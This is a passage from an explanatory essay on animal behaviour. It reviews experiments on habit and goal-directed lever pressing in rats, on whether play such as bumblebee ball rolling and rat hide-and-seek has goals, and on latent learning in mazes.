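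How the food is scheduled also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, as when an animal forages in a patch that doesn't run out. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, as when a flower refills with nectar. In a 1983 experiment, rats on ratio schedules were sensitive to devaluation but rats on interval schedules were not, after only two sessions of 30 rewards each on these schedules. The result was the same whether the experimenters matched the groups for the chance that a press would produce food or for how often food arrived.

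Perez and Dickinson explain the difference by how strongly a rat's rate of pressing affects its rate of reward. On a ratio schedule, the reward rate is *Y* = *nB*, where *B* is the number of presses per minute and *n* is the chance that a press earns a pellet. If one press in ten earns a pellet, a rat that speeds up from 20 to 40 presses a minute goes from 2 pellets a minute to 4. For an interval schedule, a widely used formula is *Y* = *B*/(*tB* + *a*), where *t* is the average interval in minutes and *a* is a constant that depends on the conditions. If *t* and *a* are both 1, the same increase in pressing takes the rat from about 0.95 pellets a minute to about 0.98. The rat gains almost nothing by pressing faster, so it has little chance to learn that its pressing affects how much food it gets.

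This account could also explain why practice produces habits. A well-trained rat presses and receives food at steady rates, so even on a ratio schedule it rarely experiences the two rates changing together. Nelson's own experiments fit this idea. His rats formed habits as their pressing became steady, and when he disrupted well-established pressing by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, they became sensitive to the food's value again.

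Rats with two levers and two foods usually stay goal-directed for longer. In experiments from the 1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that extensively trained actions remained sensitive to devaluation, and in one case became more so. Perez and Dickinson describe a later experiment in which rats with two levers remained sensitive on interval schedules that produced habits in rats with only one. A rat that moves between levers keeps seeing one food stop and another begin, so it keeps experiencing the connection between its actions and their results. Animals in the wild can nearly always do more than one thing, so habits may be less common there than in a box with one lever.

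### Has the shift to habit held up?

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) says the shift from goal-directed action to habit has been repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. This overstates the evidence, at least for humans. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to produce habits in people, including attempts to repeat what it describes as the only earlier demonstration that extra training alone could do so. In that earlier study, participants pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In some of the other failed experiments, participants were only told that an outcome had lost its value. The paper suggests that this instruction may have prompted them to think about their goals, which would have hidden any habit.

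The results from rats are less uniform than the classic experiments suggest. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that rats trained to press for alcohol still pressed less after being given some beforehand, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. They were on a ratio schedule, so this may not conflict with Perez and Dickinson's account. Between the two tests, some rats became more sensitive to this devaluation and others less. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) is harder to explain, because rats on an interval schedule showed no reliable effect of devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions but a clear one after 16, the reverse of the expected order. Long training can turn a rat's action into a habit, but no particular number of rewards or sessions reliably does so.

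### When a rat keeps pressing

A rat that keeps pressing for food after researchers have tried to make the food less appealing may be acting out of habit, but it's also possible that this devaluation didn't work well enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers have mistaken goal-directed actions for habits for this reason. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps but would still like one more is acting sensibly if they keep pressing the key that delivers them.

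The animal may also not know that its needs have changed what the outcome is worth. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an online essay, describes hungry rats that could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats favoured the lever only if they had previously had sugar water while thirsty and so had learned how good it was in that state. Heyes and Dickinson use this finding to show how an experimenter could wrongly conclude that a rat has no goal.

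An animal acting out of habit may still know what its action brings. In experiments that Nelson reviews, researchers temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, in rats that had been extensively trained to press a lever for food. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. Evidently they had still known what the lever produced, but that knowledge had stopped controlling what they did.

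### When there is no food to take away

Both kinds of test need an outcome that the experimenter can separate from the action. This is easy with lever pressing, because the rat can eat pellets without pressing and press without getting pellets. It is much harder with a kitten stalking a leaf. If the kitten stalks for the sake of stalking, the action is itself the outcome. The experimenter then cannot make the kitten dislike the outcome in advance and let it stalk without getting that outcome, or provide the outcome whether or not the kitten stalks.

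Exploration looks more promising, because the animal might gain information from it. An experimenter could show a rat what is in the far corner of a maze and see whether it still goes there. If the rat stops going, this might only mean that it approaches unfamiliar places and the corner is now familiar. The experimenter has changed both the stimulus and the value of the outcome, a problem that the design of the 1981 experiment avoided.

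The action may still show other signs of a goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who thought goal-directed systems have persistence, meaning they keep on course when disturbed, and plasticity, meaning they can reach the same end by different routes. The biologist Ernst Mayr emphasised that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint. Improvement with practice is another possible sign, since we might expect an animal that is trying to do something to get better at it.

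None of these signs is enough to establish a represented goal. Nagel's own example of persistence and plasticity was the human body keeping its blood at about 90 per cent water, which doesn't require anyone to want anything. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom and stops there. Thorndike's cats got faster at escaping their boxes with practice, but he explained this by habit. Improvement also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Someone studying bumblebees that roll small balls could time how fast a ball travels or count how often the bee falls off, and only one of these measures might relate to the bee's goal, if it has one.

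Switching to another means when the usual one is blocked is probably the best of the four signs. If two actions have little in common except their result, the result is a likely reason for the switch. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young, and it adjusts the display closely to the predator's position and movement. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. But flexible behaviour can still come from simple rules, as the hunting spider *Portia* shows. A better test is to block the display and see whether the bird finds another way to protect its young.

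If an animal doesn't show these signs, that is also only weak evidence that it has no goal, partly because goals change. Okasha points out that people often drop a goal halfway or lose interest when their first attempt fails.

| Result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The animal gives up at the first obstacle | A strong and lasting desire for the end in question | A weak goal, or one it dropped for something better |
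| It doesn't improve with practice | The idea that it is learning to reach the end the observer measured | A different goal, or one it already reaches as well as it can |
| It carries on after reaching the supposed end | The idea that this was the end it was pursuing | A goal with no finishing point, such as staying warm |
| It doesn't try another means when one is blocked | Flexible knowledge of how to reach that end | A goal that it knows only one way to reach |

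There may be no single correct test. Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that no one model fits every purposive action. He also notes that actions that aren't purposive are a mixed group, including reflexes and learned responses, so ruling out a goal doesn't show what is producing the behaviour.

With looser signs, an observer can always find some goal that fits. Heyes and Dickinson complain that people readily explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what the plant wants, and they insist that researchers say when such an explanation would be unacceptable. An observer of play or exploration should therefore name a possible goal beforehand and predict what the animal would do if it had that goal. If a kitten stalking a leaf is trying to catch it, the kitten should stop or do something else with the leaf once it has caught it. If it lets the leaf go and stalks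 it again, it may want to keep the leaf moving, in which case it should bat a leaf that lies still. If it wants to stalk for its own sake, it should look for something else to stalk when the leaf is gone. A kitten that merely responds to small moving things would stalk the next one that came past but would have no reason to look for one.

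## Is play behaviour without a goal?

Researchers who study play define it more carefully than most people do when they say that a kitten stalking a leaf is playing. Many use five criteria that the American biologist Gordon Burghardt proposed in 2005. *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) applied these criteria to insects.

1. The behaviour is not fully functional where it occurs, so it doesn't bring the animal food, a mate or shelter at the time.
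2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself, and the animal needs no other reward to do it.
3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour, for example in the movements involved or the age at which it appears.
4. The animal repeats it, but not rigidly. This excludes one-off accidents, and also the pacing of a caged bear that puts its feet in the same places every time.
5. The animal begins it when relaxed, and not because it is under stress.

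A behaviour has to meet all five criteria to count as play, but none of them rules out a goal. The requirement that play is not fully functional excludes an obvious benefit at the time, but it allows a benefit later in life or an aim within the activity. A kitten that badly wants to catch a leaf can be playing just as much as one with no outcome in mind. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether playing animals have goals, and the bumblebee study is a good place to start because it argued that the bees had none.

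### Bumblebees and wooden balls

The study grew out of a chance observation. In 2017 some of the same researchers taught bumblebees to roll a ball to get food. Between experiments they left balls in the tunnel that led from the hive to the food, and they noticed that bees often walked over the balls and rolled them, although they had plenty of room to go around them.

In their first experiment, Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave 45 bees a clear path from the nest to a constant supply of sugar solution and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls, each 15 mm across, lay on one side of the path, and nine balls stuck to the floor lay on the other. The bees had access for three hours a day over 18 days. To exclude accidental bumps, the researchers counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head on, climbed onto it and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds. They counted 910 rolls,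 with each bee making between 1 and 117.

Before their first roll, the bees showed no clear preference, entering the area with fixed balls 99 times and the area with loose balls 118 times. Afterwards they entered the fixed-ball area 952 times and the loose-ball area 1,467 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Something about balls that move evidently attracted them. But the loose balls were on the right of the path and the fixed ones on the left, so a habit of turning right could have contributed if the sides never changed. The bees also kept visiting the fixed balls, which received about two-fifths of the later entries.

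The researchers tried to rule out more practical reasons for rolling. Bees looking for food should have probed the balls with their tongues or bitten them, but none did. Bees clearing away clutter should have moved the balls out of the way, but the bees rolled them in all directions, including onto the path. Males might have mistaken the balls for mates. They touched the loose balls 528 times, including 330 rolls, but the researchers never saw them make mating movements on a ball. All 16 mating attempts they recorded were with female bees.

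Young bees rolled the most, particularly between three and seven days after emerging as adults. This could have been because of their age or because the balls were new to them. In a second experiment, researchers therefore gave loose balls that were equally new to all the bees to 13 that were at most three days old and 33 that were at least ten days old. Eleven of the 13 young bees rolled balls, compared with 14 of the 33 older ones, and the young bees averaged 11 rolls each while the older bees averaged 4. Age therefore had an effect separate from novelty, which makes the bees more like young mammals, whose play often rises and then falls as they grow up.

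The third experiment tested whether rolling balls was rewarding. For two days, 42 female bees had to pass through a coloured chamber on the way to their food. The researchers alternated between a blue chamber and a yellow one every 20 minutes. Only one colour contained balls, blue for half the bees and yellow for the other half. Each bee then chose between two empty chambers, one of each colour, with barriers that kept it from seeing inside before it chose.

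The bees tended to choose the colour where they had found balls (P = 0.026). If the balls had made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 26 times in 1,000. Half the bees had found the balls in the yellow chamber and half in the blue one. Most bees in both groups liked yellow, but a bias shared by both groups can't explain why they differed. The size of the effect is much less certain. The published estimate implies that the odds of choosing yellow were about 5.5 times as high for bees that had found balls in the yellow chamber as for the other group, and its standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 24.

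The comparison was also between a chamber with balls and one without, so the bees may have liked a place with objects in it, whether or not they could roll them. This is less likely because bees in the first experiment preferred loose balls to fixed ones. Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that rolling itself rewards the bees. The behaviour also meets Burghardt's other criteria reasonably well, although Galpayage Dona and colleagues could not rule out that bees roll balls because a laboratory is less stimulating than the outdoors.

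### The argument from speed

Galpayage Dona and colleagues argued that ball rolling is not goal-directed. Bumblebees get faster at handling flowers with experience, and the researchers expected them to improve similarly at rolling balls if it served a more practical purpose. They found that the bees did not get faster, and took this as a sign that the rolling was play and had no goal.

Speed is a reasonable measure for a bee collecting food. But a bee trying to stay on the ball, or to keep it turning as long as possible, would have no reason to hurry, just as a child on a swing doesn't try to finish each swing sooner.

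The speed data are also weak evidence that nothing changed. The correlation between experience and speed was −0.39, based on 22 points, with P = 0.06. If anything, the bees were slowing down, and a P value so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 can't establish that there was no trend. The 22 points appear to be average speeds for each day of age from day 2 to day 23. If so, the data can't separate the effects of practice from those of ageing, because older bees might have become more skilful but less vigorous.

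Even if the bees had improved, that would not have shown that they had a goal. *Object manipulation and affordance learning in Drosophila* reports that adult fruit flies learn to push small balls without any explicit reward. They seem to learn that balls can be pushed, since flies that first meet an immobile ball take longer to start pushing. A fly could learn this because it was trying to move the ball, or because its nervous system learns such things whatever the fly is trying to do.

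The bee paper also suggests that rolling the balls involved "some type of intentionality", because the bees could easily have avoided them. This conflicts with the idea that rolling had no goal, since it's difficult to see how a bee could roll a ball intentionally without at least aiming to roll it. The paper may mean only that the bees had no purpose beyond rolling the balls, which would be a more modest and more plausible claim.

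The tracks of the balls are better evidence for the modest claim. The 2017 experiment had shown that bumblebees can move a ball to a particular place when food depends on it. Left to themselves, bees rolled the balls in various directions and often kept going after they reached the outer wall. This counts against their trying to get the balls somewhere. But it doesn't do much to show whether the rolling itself was their goal, and the usual tests for a goal don't help much when an action and its outcome are so hard to separate.

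### Octopuses, flies and ravens

In *Exploration, play, and habituation in octopuses* (1999), Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave floating pill bottles to eight giant Pacific octopuses. Only two repeatedly squirted water at the bottle, and the tank's current brought it back to them, so this is weak evidence about octopuses in general. But those two waited for the bottle to return before squirting it again, which looks more like an attempt to produce an effect than rolling a ball in any direction, as bumblebees do.

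A fruit fly hardly has to do anything to ride a spinning disc. Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, gave flies access to a small one, which they called a carousel. According to Northumbria University's *Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (2025), 95 flies each lived under a small dome with a spinning disc, food and water for 3 to 14 days, while another 95 lived with a disc that did not spin. Many flies avoided the spinning disc, but others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. The researchers distinguished deliberate visits, in which a fly walked onto the disc, from uncoordinated jumps, and found that accidental arrivals were rare among the flies that used the carousel most.

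When two discs took turns spinning, some flies moved from one to the other to follow the motion. A fly that merely liked a certain spot would have stayed there when the disc stopped, so the motion evidently attracted these flies. This doesn't show that they stepped onto the disc because they expected to be spun, since the sight of movement alone could have drawn them in.

Insects also differ in what they find attractive. Bumblebees came to prefer loose balls, but *Drosophila learn to prefer immobile spherical objects through repeated physical interaction* reports that flies came to strongly prefer balls that did not move. An insect that keeps returning to a ball therefore does not necessarily want to roll it.

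Most of these experiments used captive animals, which have food, face few dangers and perhaps have little else to do. In *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, Bapat, Kempf and colleagues (2025) studied ravens that fly freely in the Austrian Alps, although these birds regularly take food from the enclosures of a wildlife park. They saw object play in 12 per cent of 3,257 short observations of 163 ravens. Younger birds played more, but about half of the adults observed played at least once.

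Bapat and colleagues studied whether ravens play to explore their surroundings or to deal with each other. Exploration would explain why young ravens play more, and social purposes would explain why adults continue. In a second set of 488 bouts of play, 116 of the 270 bouts that involved handling an object also led to social interaction over it, such as offering it or stealing it. The results fit both explanations, but they depend partly on the researchers' definition of play, which included offering an object to another bird. A raven that shows a stick to a possible partner may have a fairly clear goal, even if it has no use for the stick.

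### Goals adopted in play

Rats can learn a game with a built-in goal. In *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Hide and Seek in Rats* (2019), Reinhold and colleagues taught rats to play hide-and-seek with an experimenter in a room full of hiding places. If the experimenter shut the rat in a box at the start, the rat had to come out and find her. If she left the box open, it had to hide. The rats got no food for playing. When they found her or she found them, she tickled and played with them.

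When the rats hid, they made few sounds and preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones, a preference they didn't show when seeking. This suggests that they were trying not to be seen and hadn't just learned the game as a set of moves that lead to tickling, since an opaque box has no obvious advantage for a rat that only wants to be tickled. Rats tend to like dark places anyway, so the preference alone isn't conclusive, but a liking for the dark doesn't easily explain why they showed it only when hiding. The rats also often ran off and hid again once the experimenter had found them, which delayed the tickling.

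Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist who was not involved in the study, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the rats had learned the game and also wanted to play it. If she is right, a hiding rat might have two goals at once, to avoid being found and, by doing so, to play. Outside the game, it would gain nothing by staying hidden from a friendly experimenter. The experimenters assigned the goal of hiding, and the rat seems to have adopted it for the length of the game.

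The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz argue that people go further and invent such goals for themselves. Normally we try to get what we want with the least effort, so a child who wants a pencil from across the room walks straight to it. A child who is playing may decide to reach it without stepping on the cracks in the floor, an arbitrary goal that takes needless effort. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), Chu and Schulz found that children aged four and five acted efficiently when they simply had to fetch or find something, but went to unnecessary effort when they did similar tasks as play. When the children saw other people act inefficiently, they also inferred that those people were playing.

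Chu and Schulz think this apparent waste may help learning in the long run. An invented goal gives a child a problem to make plans for, and some of those plans may prove useful elsewhere. On this view, play has plenty of goals, but it differs from ordinary action because the player can choose goals that would not otherwise be worth pursuing and can drop them without losing much. This explains a good deal about human games, in which players want to score within the rules of a match, not just to put the ball in the net.

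It is less clear how far the view extends to animals. They do accept needless disadvantages. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) describes self-handicapping, in which a playing animal puts itself at a disadvantage, for example by moving awkwardly or by giving its opponent a turn in a play fight. The bumblebees also put themselves at a disadvantage when they left a clear path to food. But these behaviours don't show that the animals had invented a goal. A bee may leave the path because a loose ball attracts it, much as a flower would.

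To invent a goal in a pretend game, an animal would also have to keep track of something that isn't there. Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested this ability in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi* (2026). Kanzi was a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people through symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose the cup with the remaining pretend juice about two-thirds of the time, well above the half expected from guessing. Given a choice between real and pretend juice, he usually chose the real juice, so he probably didn't think the empty cup was full.

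This suggests that Kanzi could follow a pretence. But he was answering people's questions and had spent decades among them, so the study doesn't show that bonobos invent pretend games or goals on their own.

Apes also seem to have more ordinary goals in play, such as finding a partner. López-Valdés and Platas-Neri (2026), in *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes*, collected 398 distinct signals from 29 studies, including gestures, postures and facial expressions. An ape that invites another presumably wants a partner. Researchers could test this by checking whether it tries a different signal when ignored and stops inviting once the other ape joins in.

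### What play may be for

Play uses energy and exposes animals to injury and predators. St John Wallis and colleagues give the usual evolutionary argument that its benefits must therefore outweigh these drawbacks. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because natural selection can preserve a behaviour with such drawbacks when it comes with something useful. One theory they mention is that play began as a by-product of exploration. If so, selection might have favoured curiosity, and play might have come with it.

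The oldest and most obvious idea is that play is practice. Kittens, for example, stalk leaves before they grow up to stalk mice. In a press release by Weigmann, Michael Brecht, one of the researchers who studied the hide-and-seek rats, suggests that the game lets the rats practise a behaviour that matters in evolution. Galpayage Dona and colleagues similarly suggest that rolling balls may help bees to handle flowers. They note that bees rolled balls most at an age when an important part of the bumblebee brain is changing rapidly. But they did not test whether the bees that rolled more balls were later better with flowers.

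Studies that have looked for such improvements give mixed results. In *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth* (2015), Berghänel and colleagues found that young Assamese macaques that spent more time running and jumping in play acquired movement skills earlier but grew more slowly. This is good evidence that play slowed their growth and fairly good evidence that it helped them acquire the skills. The researchers observed the monkeys without controlling how much they played, so monkeys that were developing quickly for other reasons might also have played more.

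Tim Caro tested the practice theory directly with domestic cats in *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation in cats* (1980). Kittens that had objects to play with did not become better hunters than kittens that had none. Similarly, Lynda Sharpe found in *Play fighting does not affect subsequent fighting success in wild meerkats* (2005) that meerkats that play-fought more when young were no more likely to win serious fights as adults.

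These results count against the theory that play trains exactly the skill it resembles, but weaker versions could still be true. A kitten raised without toys may get enough practice from real prey to catch up, or play may speed up learning without changing how skilled the adult becomes. Supporters could use such explanations to explain away the next failed test, unless they say in advance when the benefit should appear and in which skill.

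Marek Špinka and colleagues proposed in 2001 that play is instead training for the unexpected. A playing animal puts itself off balance, loses control and has to recover. It might learn to cope with mishaps in general without becoming a better hunter or fighter. This would explain self-handicapping, which is hard to explain if play is practice for winning, and it is consistent with Caro and Sharpe's failure to find improvements in specific skills.

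The best evidence that St John Wallis and colleagues describe for this theory comes from rats. Researchers raised young rats alone, without playmates, and later tested them on a task in which the rewarded choice switched. These rats adapted less flexibly and were more inclined to persist with their old responses. Isolation deprives a rat of much more than play, so this alone is weak evidence. In one of the experiments, however, an hour of social play a day partly restored the rats' flexibility, although it did not reverse a change found in the front of their brains. An hour with another rat also includes sniffing, huddling and other contact, so play may not be the only cause of this partial recovery.

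Play may also help animals form or keep social bonds. Norscia, Collarini and Cordoni (2026, *The play fever*) watched two groups each of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and human toddlers with their carers. When some individuals began to play, others were more likely to start within three minutes than in comparable periods without play. The effect was stronger in groups where friendly interactions were more common relative to hostile ones. Play may make a group friendlier, or friendly animals may be more willing to play, and observations of this kind can't show which is true.

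Sharpe's *Frequency of social play does not affect dispersal partnerships in wild meerkats* (2005) doesn't support the idea that play creates lasting bonds. The meerkats she studied did not tend to leave their group with the partners they had played with most. Play could still ease tension at the time, or matter more to apes than to meerkats. López-Valdés and Platas-Neri list several other proposed functions, including reducing anxiety and letting animals judge their own strength and that of others.

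A single function probably doesn't explain all play. A fly on a carousel, for example, doesn't practise fighting or form social bonds. Triphan and colleagues suggest that passive movement trains the fly's internal model of its own body by letting it feel movements it didn't cause. They don't claim to have shown this, but flies are convenient for testing it. Leipzig University's *voluntary passive movement and its ethological relevance* describes a plan to test whether males that have used a carousel do better when competing for mates. If they do, there will be good reason to think the behaviour has a function, even though the flies won't know what it is.

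### Which goals does play have?

The evidence looks less contradictory when sorted by what people mean by "goal". Ball rolling and hide-and-seek both count as play, but they differ on most of the five meanings of the word.

| Sense of "goal" | Bumblebees rolling balls | Rats playing hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary function | Unknown; practice at handling flowers is one candidate | Unknown; practice at hiding and searching is one candidate |
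| Assigned goal | None; nobody trained these bees to roll | To hide or to find the experimenter |
| Represented goal | Not shown, though a bee could aim at the rolling itself | Likely, because the choice of hiding place suited the role |
| Ascribed goal | "It wants to roll balls" predicts where the bee goes, but not where it takes the ball | "It wants to stay hidden" predicts opaque boxes and few sounds |
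| Reward | Probably the rolling itself | Tickling and, perhaps, the game |

The bees show that play can be rewarding, and may have an evolutionary function, without any sign that the animal represents an end beyond the activity. This does not prove that bees have no goal in any sense, but the fact that rolling rewards them does not prove that they are aiming at something either. Whether such an inner reward should itself count as a goal depends partly on how one understands curiosity, which raises the same problem.

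Hide-and-seek is much harder to describe as behaviour without a goal. The rat gets no food from the game, and hiding well has no evident use outside it, but the rat's behaviour within the game makes sense as an attempt to stay hidden. So a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals can include a rat that hides well. The definition is harder to apply to a bee rolling a ball, because nobody has yet found anything the bee could succeed or fail at.

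### Play as evidence of sentience

Researchers also cite play as evidence that animals are sentient. Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that ball rolling has "actual hedonic value" for bumblebees, meaning that it feels good to them. The philosopher Heather Browning was more cautious, saying in Scientific American's *Ball-Rolling Bumble Bees Just Wanna Have Fun* that play can raise the probability of sentience when combined with other evidence, such as learning ability and a complex brain.

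This inference treats reward as evidence of feeling. People usually play because they enjoy it, and an animal that plays when relaxed and in need of nothing may do so for the same reason. But the colour test shows only that bees returned to a place where they had found balls, and a signal in the brain could produce this preference without the bee feeling anything. Galpayage told Scientific American that the research did not show what motivated the bees, and that finding out whether they played for pleasure would require checking which chemical messengers were active in their brains.

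The evidence is stronger for rats. St John Wallis and colleagues cite work in which rats that had been tickled to imitate play showed signs of interpreting ambiguous signals more optimistically. People in a good mood tend to do the same, so the result suggests something more general than a liking for one place or activity.

Even convincing evidence that bees enjoy rolling balls would not show that they have a goal. A bee might enjoy the movement without having sought it, just as a person can enjoy an unexpected breeze.

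## Do animals explore and learn when nothing rewards them?

Exploration has an advantage over play for researchers because it may leave the animal with knowledge, which they can test for later by giving the animal a reason to use it. Psychologists call it latent learning when an animal learns without an evident reward and shows what it learned only when it has a reason to. The first experiments on latent learning date from the 1920s, when many psychologists agreed with Thorndike that animals learn what to do because rewards strengthen their habits.

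### Rats in mazes without food

In *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats* (1929), Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day and entered fewer and fewer blind alleys. For six days, a second group found no food in the maze, ate in their home cages a couple of hours later, and barely improved. On the seventh day they found food at the end, and from the next day they made far fewer errors. A third group first found food on the third day and improved just as abruptly afterwards.

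Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a 14-unit maze. According to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, all three groups were hungry, so a difference in appetite can't explain the results. One group found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily. Another never found any. The third found none until day 11, and then found it every day.

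The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well as the rats that had found food every day, and Ormrod (2008) notes that they did slightly better. Each rat had one run a day, so by then these rats had received one reward and the others eleven. If each reward strengthens the correct turns a little, one reward should have had much less effect than eleven. The third group must have learned a good deal about the maze in the first ten days without showing it.

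The experiment separates what an animal has learned from what it does. A rat that expects no reward at the end of a maze has no reason to avoid blind alleys and may even want to explore them. Anyone who counted those visits as errors would have concluded that the rat was learning very little.

### The cognitive map

Tolman's opponents held that learning consists of connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman thought this view made the rat far too passive. He proposed that a rat exploring a maze builds a "cognitive map" of how the maze's places and paths are connected, and uses the map when it has somewhere to go. Such a map would be a world model, because it would let the rat predict where a turn leads before taking it.

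Latent learning doesn't require a map as rich as this. A rat could avoid the blind alleys if it had learned only which turns lead nowhere. A map should also help an animal choose a route it has never taken. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered 18 new ones that fanned out in different directions. About a third of the rats chose the path that pointed most nearly to where the food had been, making it the most common choice. But a lamp had been shining near the food, so some of them may simply have headed for the light.

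It's also unclear how much Tolman meant by the word "map". Psychologists often treat his account as an early theory of inner representations, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that interpreting it through later psychology badly distorts it. The evidence from the 1930s that animals knew the maze is stronger than the evidence that their knowledge took any particular form.

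### Small rewards

Critics replied that Tolman's rats had in fact been rewarded. At the end of each run, someone lifted the rat out of a confining maze and returned it to its cage, where it would later eat. Exploring new alleys might also have been rewarding. Ormrod points out that the groups given no food in the maze also improved somewhat, as would be expected if reaching the end was mildly rewarding.

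By the early 1950s, Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist, had found a way for this reply to explain the sudden change on day 12. He proposed that the size of a reward affects how vigorously an animal acts, but not how strong its habit becomes. Leaving the maze could then have built up the right habits over ten days, and the food would only have given the rats a reason to use them. This predicts the same sudden improvement as Tolman's theory, but it meant accepting Tolman's distinction between learning and performance, so the remaining disagreement was about what the rats had learned and whether they needed a reward to learn it.

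John Seward's 1949 experiment is harder to explain by habit. He let rats explore a T-shaped maze with a different-looking box at the end of each arm. He then put each rat directly into one of the boxes and fed it there. When he returned the rats to the start, most turned toward the box where they had just eaten. He had never fed them for turning that way, so food could not have strengthened the turn. The rats seem to have combined knowing which arm led to the box with knowing that the box had food in it, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined what they knew about the lever and the pellets.

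Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the dispute in 1951 and concluded that latent learning was real. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl surveyed the experiments three years later and also found more successes than failures. Many of the failures came from a different design, in which a thirsty rat passed food on its way to water and later, when hungry, had to remember where the food was. The thirsty rat might not have paid much attention to the food, so these failures are weaker evidence against latent learning than against the idea that rats learn everything in front of them.

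How experimenters arrange the unrewarded period also matters. A rat that has spent a week in a maze may do better there because it is calmer, even if it doesn't know the layout. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a study by Karn and Munn that helps separate these explanations. Some of their rats only got used to being confined, while others explored the maze for five days, with each trial ending when they reached the empty place where the food would later be. The type of experience significantly affected how the rats learned once there was a reward. The same paper reports that latent learning occurred whether or not the maze had doors that stopped rats from retracing their steps, so it didn't depend on forcing them forward.

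The experiments show that how much a rat learns about a maze doesn't depend closely on how much food it finds there. They don't show that rats learned with no reward at all, because nobody can list everything a rat might find mildly rewarding, just as nobody could list all of Macphail's contextual variables.

### Puzzles and windows

Harry Harlow and his colleagues found that monkeys will work on a problem without being given food. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), they gave four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with parts such as a pin, a hook and a hasp, which the monkeys could take apart in a certain order. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle already taken apart. After 12 days the first group was much better at solving it, although they had received no reward for opening it. When the experimenters put food inside, the monkeys' performance tended to get worse,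 perhaps because they went straight for the food and skipped steps they had learned.

In 1953 Robert Butler put monkeys in a closed box with two small doors marked by different colours. If a monkey pushed the door with the right colour, it opened and the monkey could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to push and kept pushing it, day after day, just to see the room. Butler later found that they opened the door most often to look at another monkey, less often to look at a toy train, and least often when the space outside was empty.

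These experiments show that animals can learn without food, but they also help Tolman's critics, because if a monkey will work to look through a window, a rat may well find it rewarding to look into a new alley. *Seeking motivation and reward* defines a reward as anything that makes an animal approach and strengthens that approach, and it includes new stimuli among its examples. By this definition Butler's monkeys were certainly rewarded, and it's hard to think of anything an animal explores willingly that wouldn't count. It is therefore useful to distinguish external rewards, such as food or water, from any reward that comes from exploring itself. Experimenters can remove food and water and test whether animals still explore and learn.

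### Mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, removed much of what the critics had complained about. They connected a mouse's home cage to a dark maze of tunnels and left the animal alone for seven hours while a camera filmed from below. Nobody lifted it out at the end of a run, and it could go home whenever it liked. Every path from the entrance split in two at each of six levels, making 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Junctions at the same level had the same shape, and the walls were opaque.

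Ten of the mice were thirsty, and their only water came from a port at one of the maze's dead ends. After each drop, the port gave nothing for 90 seconds. Another ten had food and water in the cage, and there was neither in the maze for them. The researchers excluded one of these mice because it hardly entered the maze.

The remaining nine mice spent 44 per cent of the night in the maze, compared with 47 per cent for the thirsty mice. They explored for 95 per cent of that time, where Rosenberg and colleagues counted any time they weren't heading straight for the exit as exploring. Even the thirsty mice explored for 84 per cent of their time in the maze. After about 90 per cent of their drinks, they left to explore, although they could have waited by the port.

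Thirst and water also made no detectable difference to how efficiently the mice searched. Rosenberg and colleagues counted how many visits to dead ends a mouse made before it had seen 32 different ones, half of the total. They divided 32 by that number to get the mouse's efficiency. A mouse that never repeated a visit would score 1, and one that chose at random at every junction would score 0.23. One mouse needed 76 visits and scored 0.42. Both groups averaged about 0.38.

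But searching this well takes little knowledge of the maze. The mice tended to keep going forward, alternate left and right turns, and choose a side branch over the straight path. A simulated mouse with these biases but no memory of the places it had visited was about 87 per cent as efficient as the real mice.

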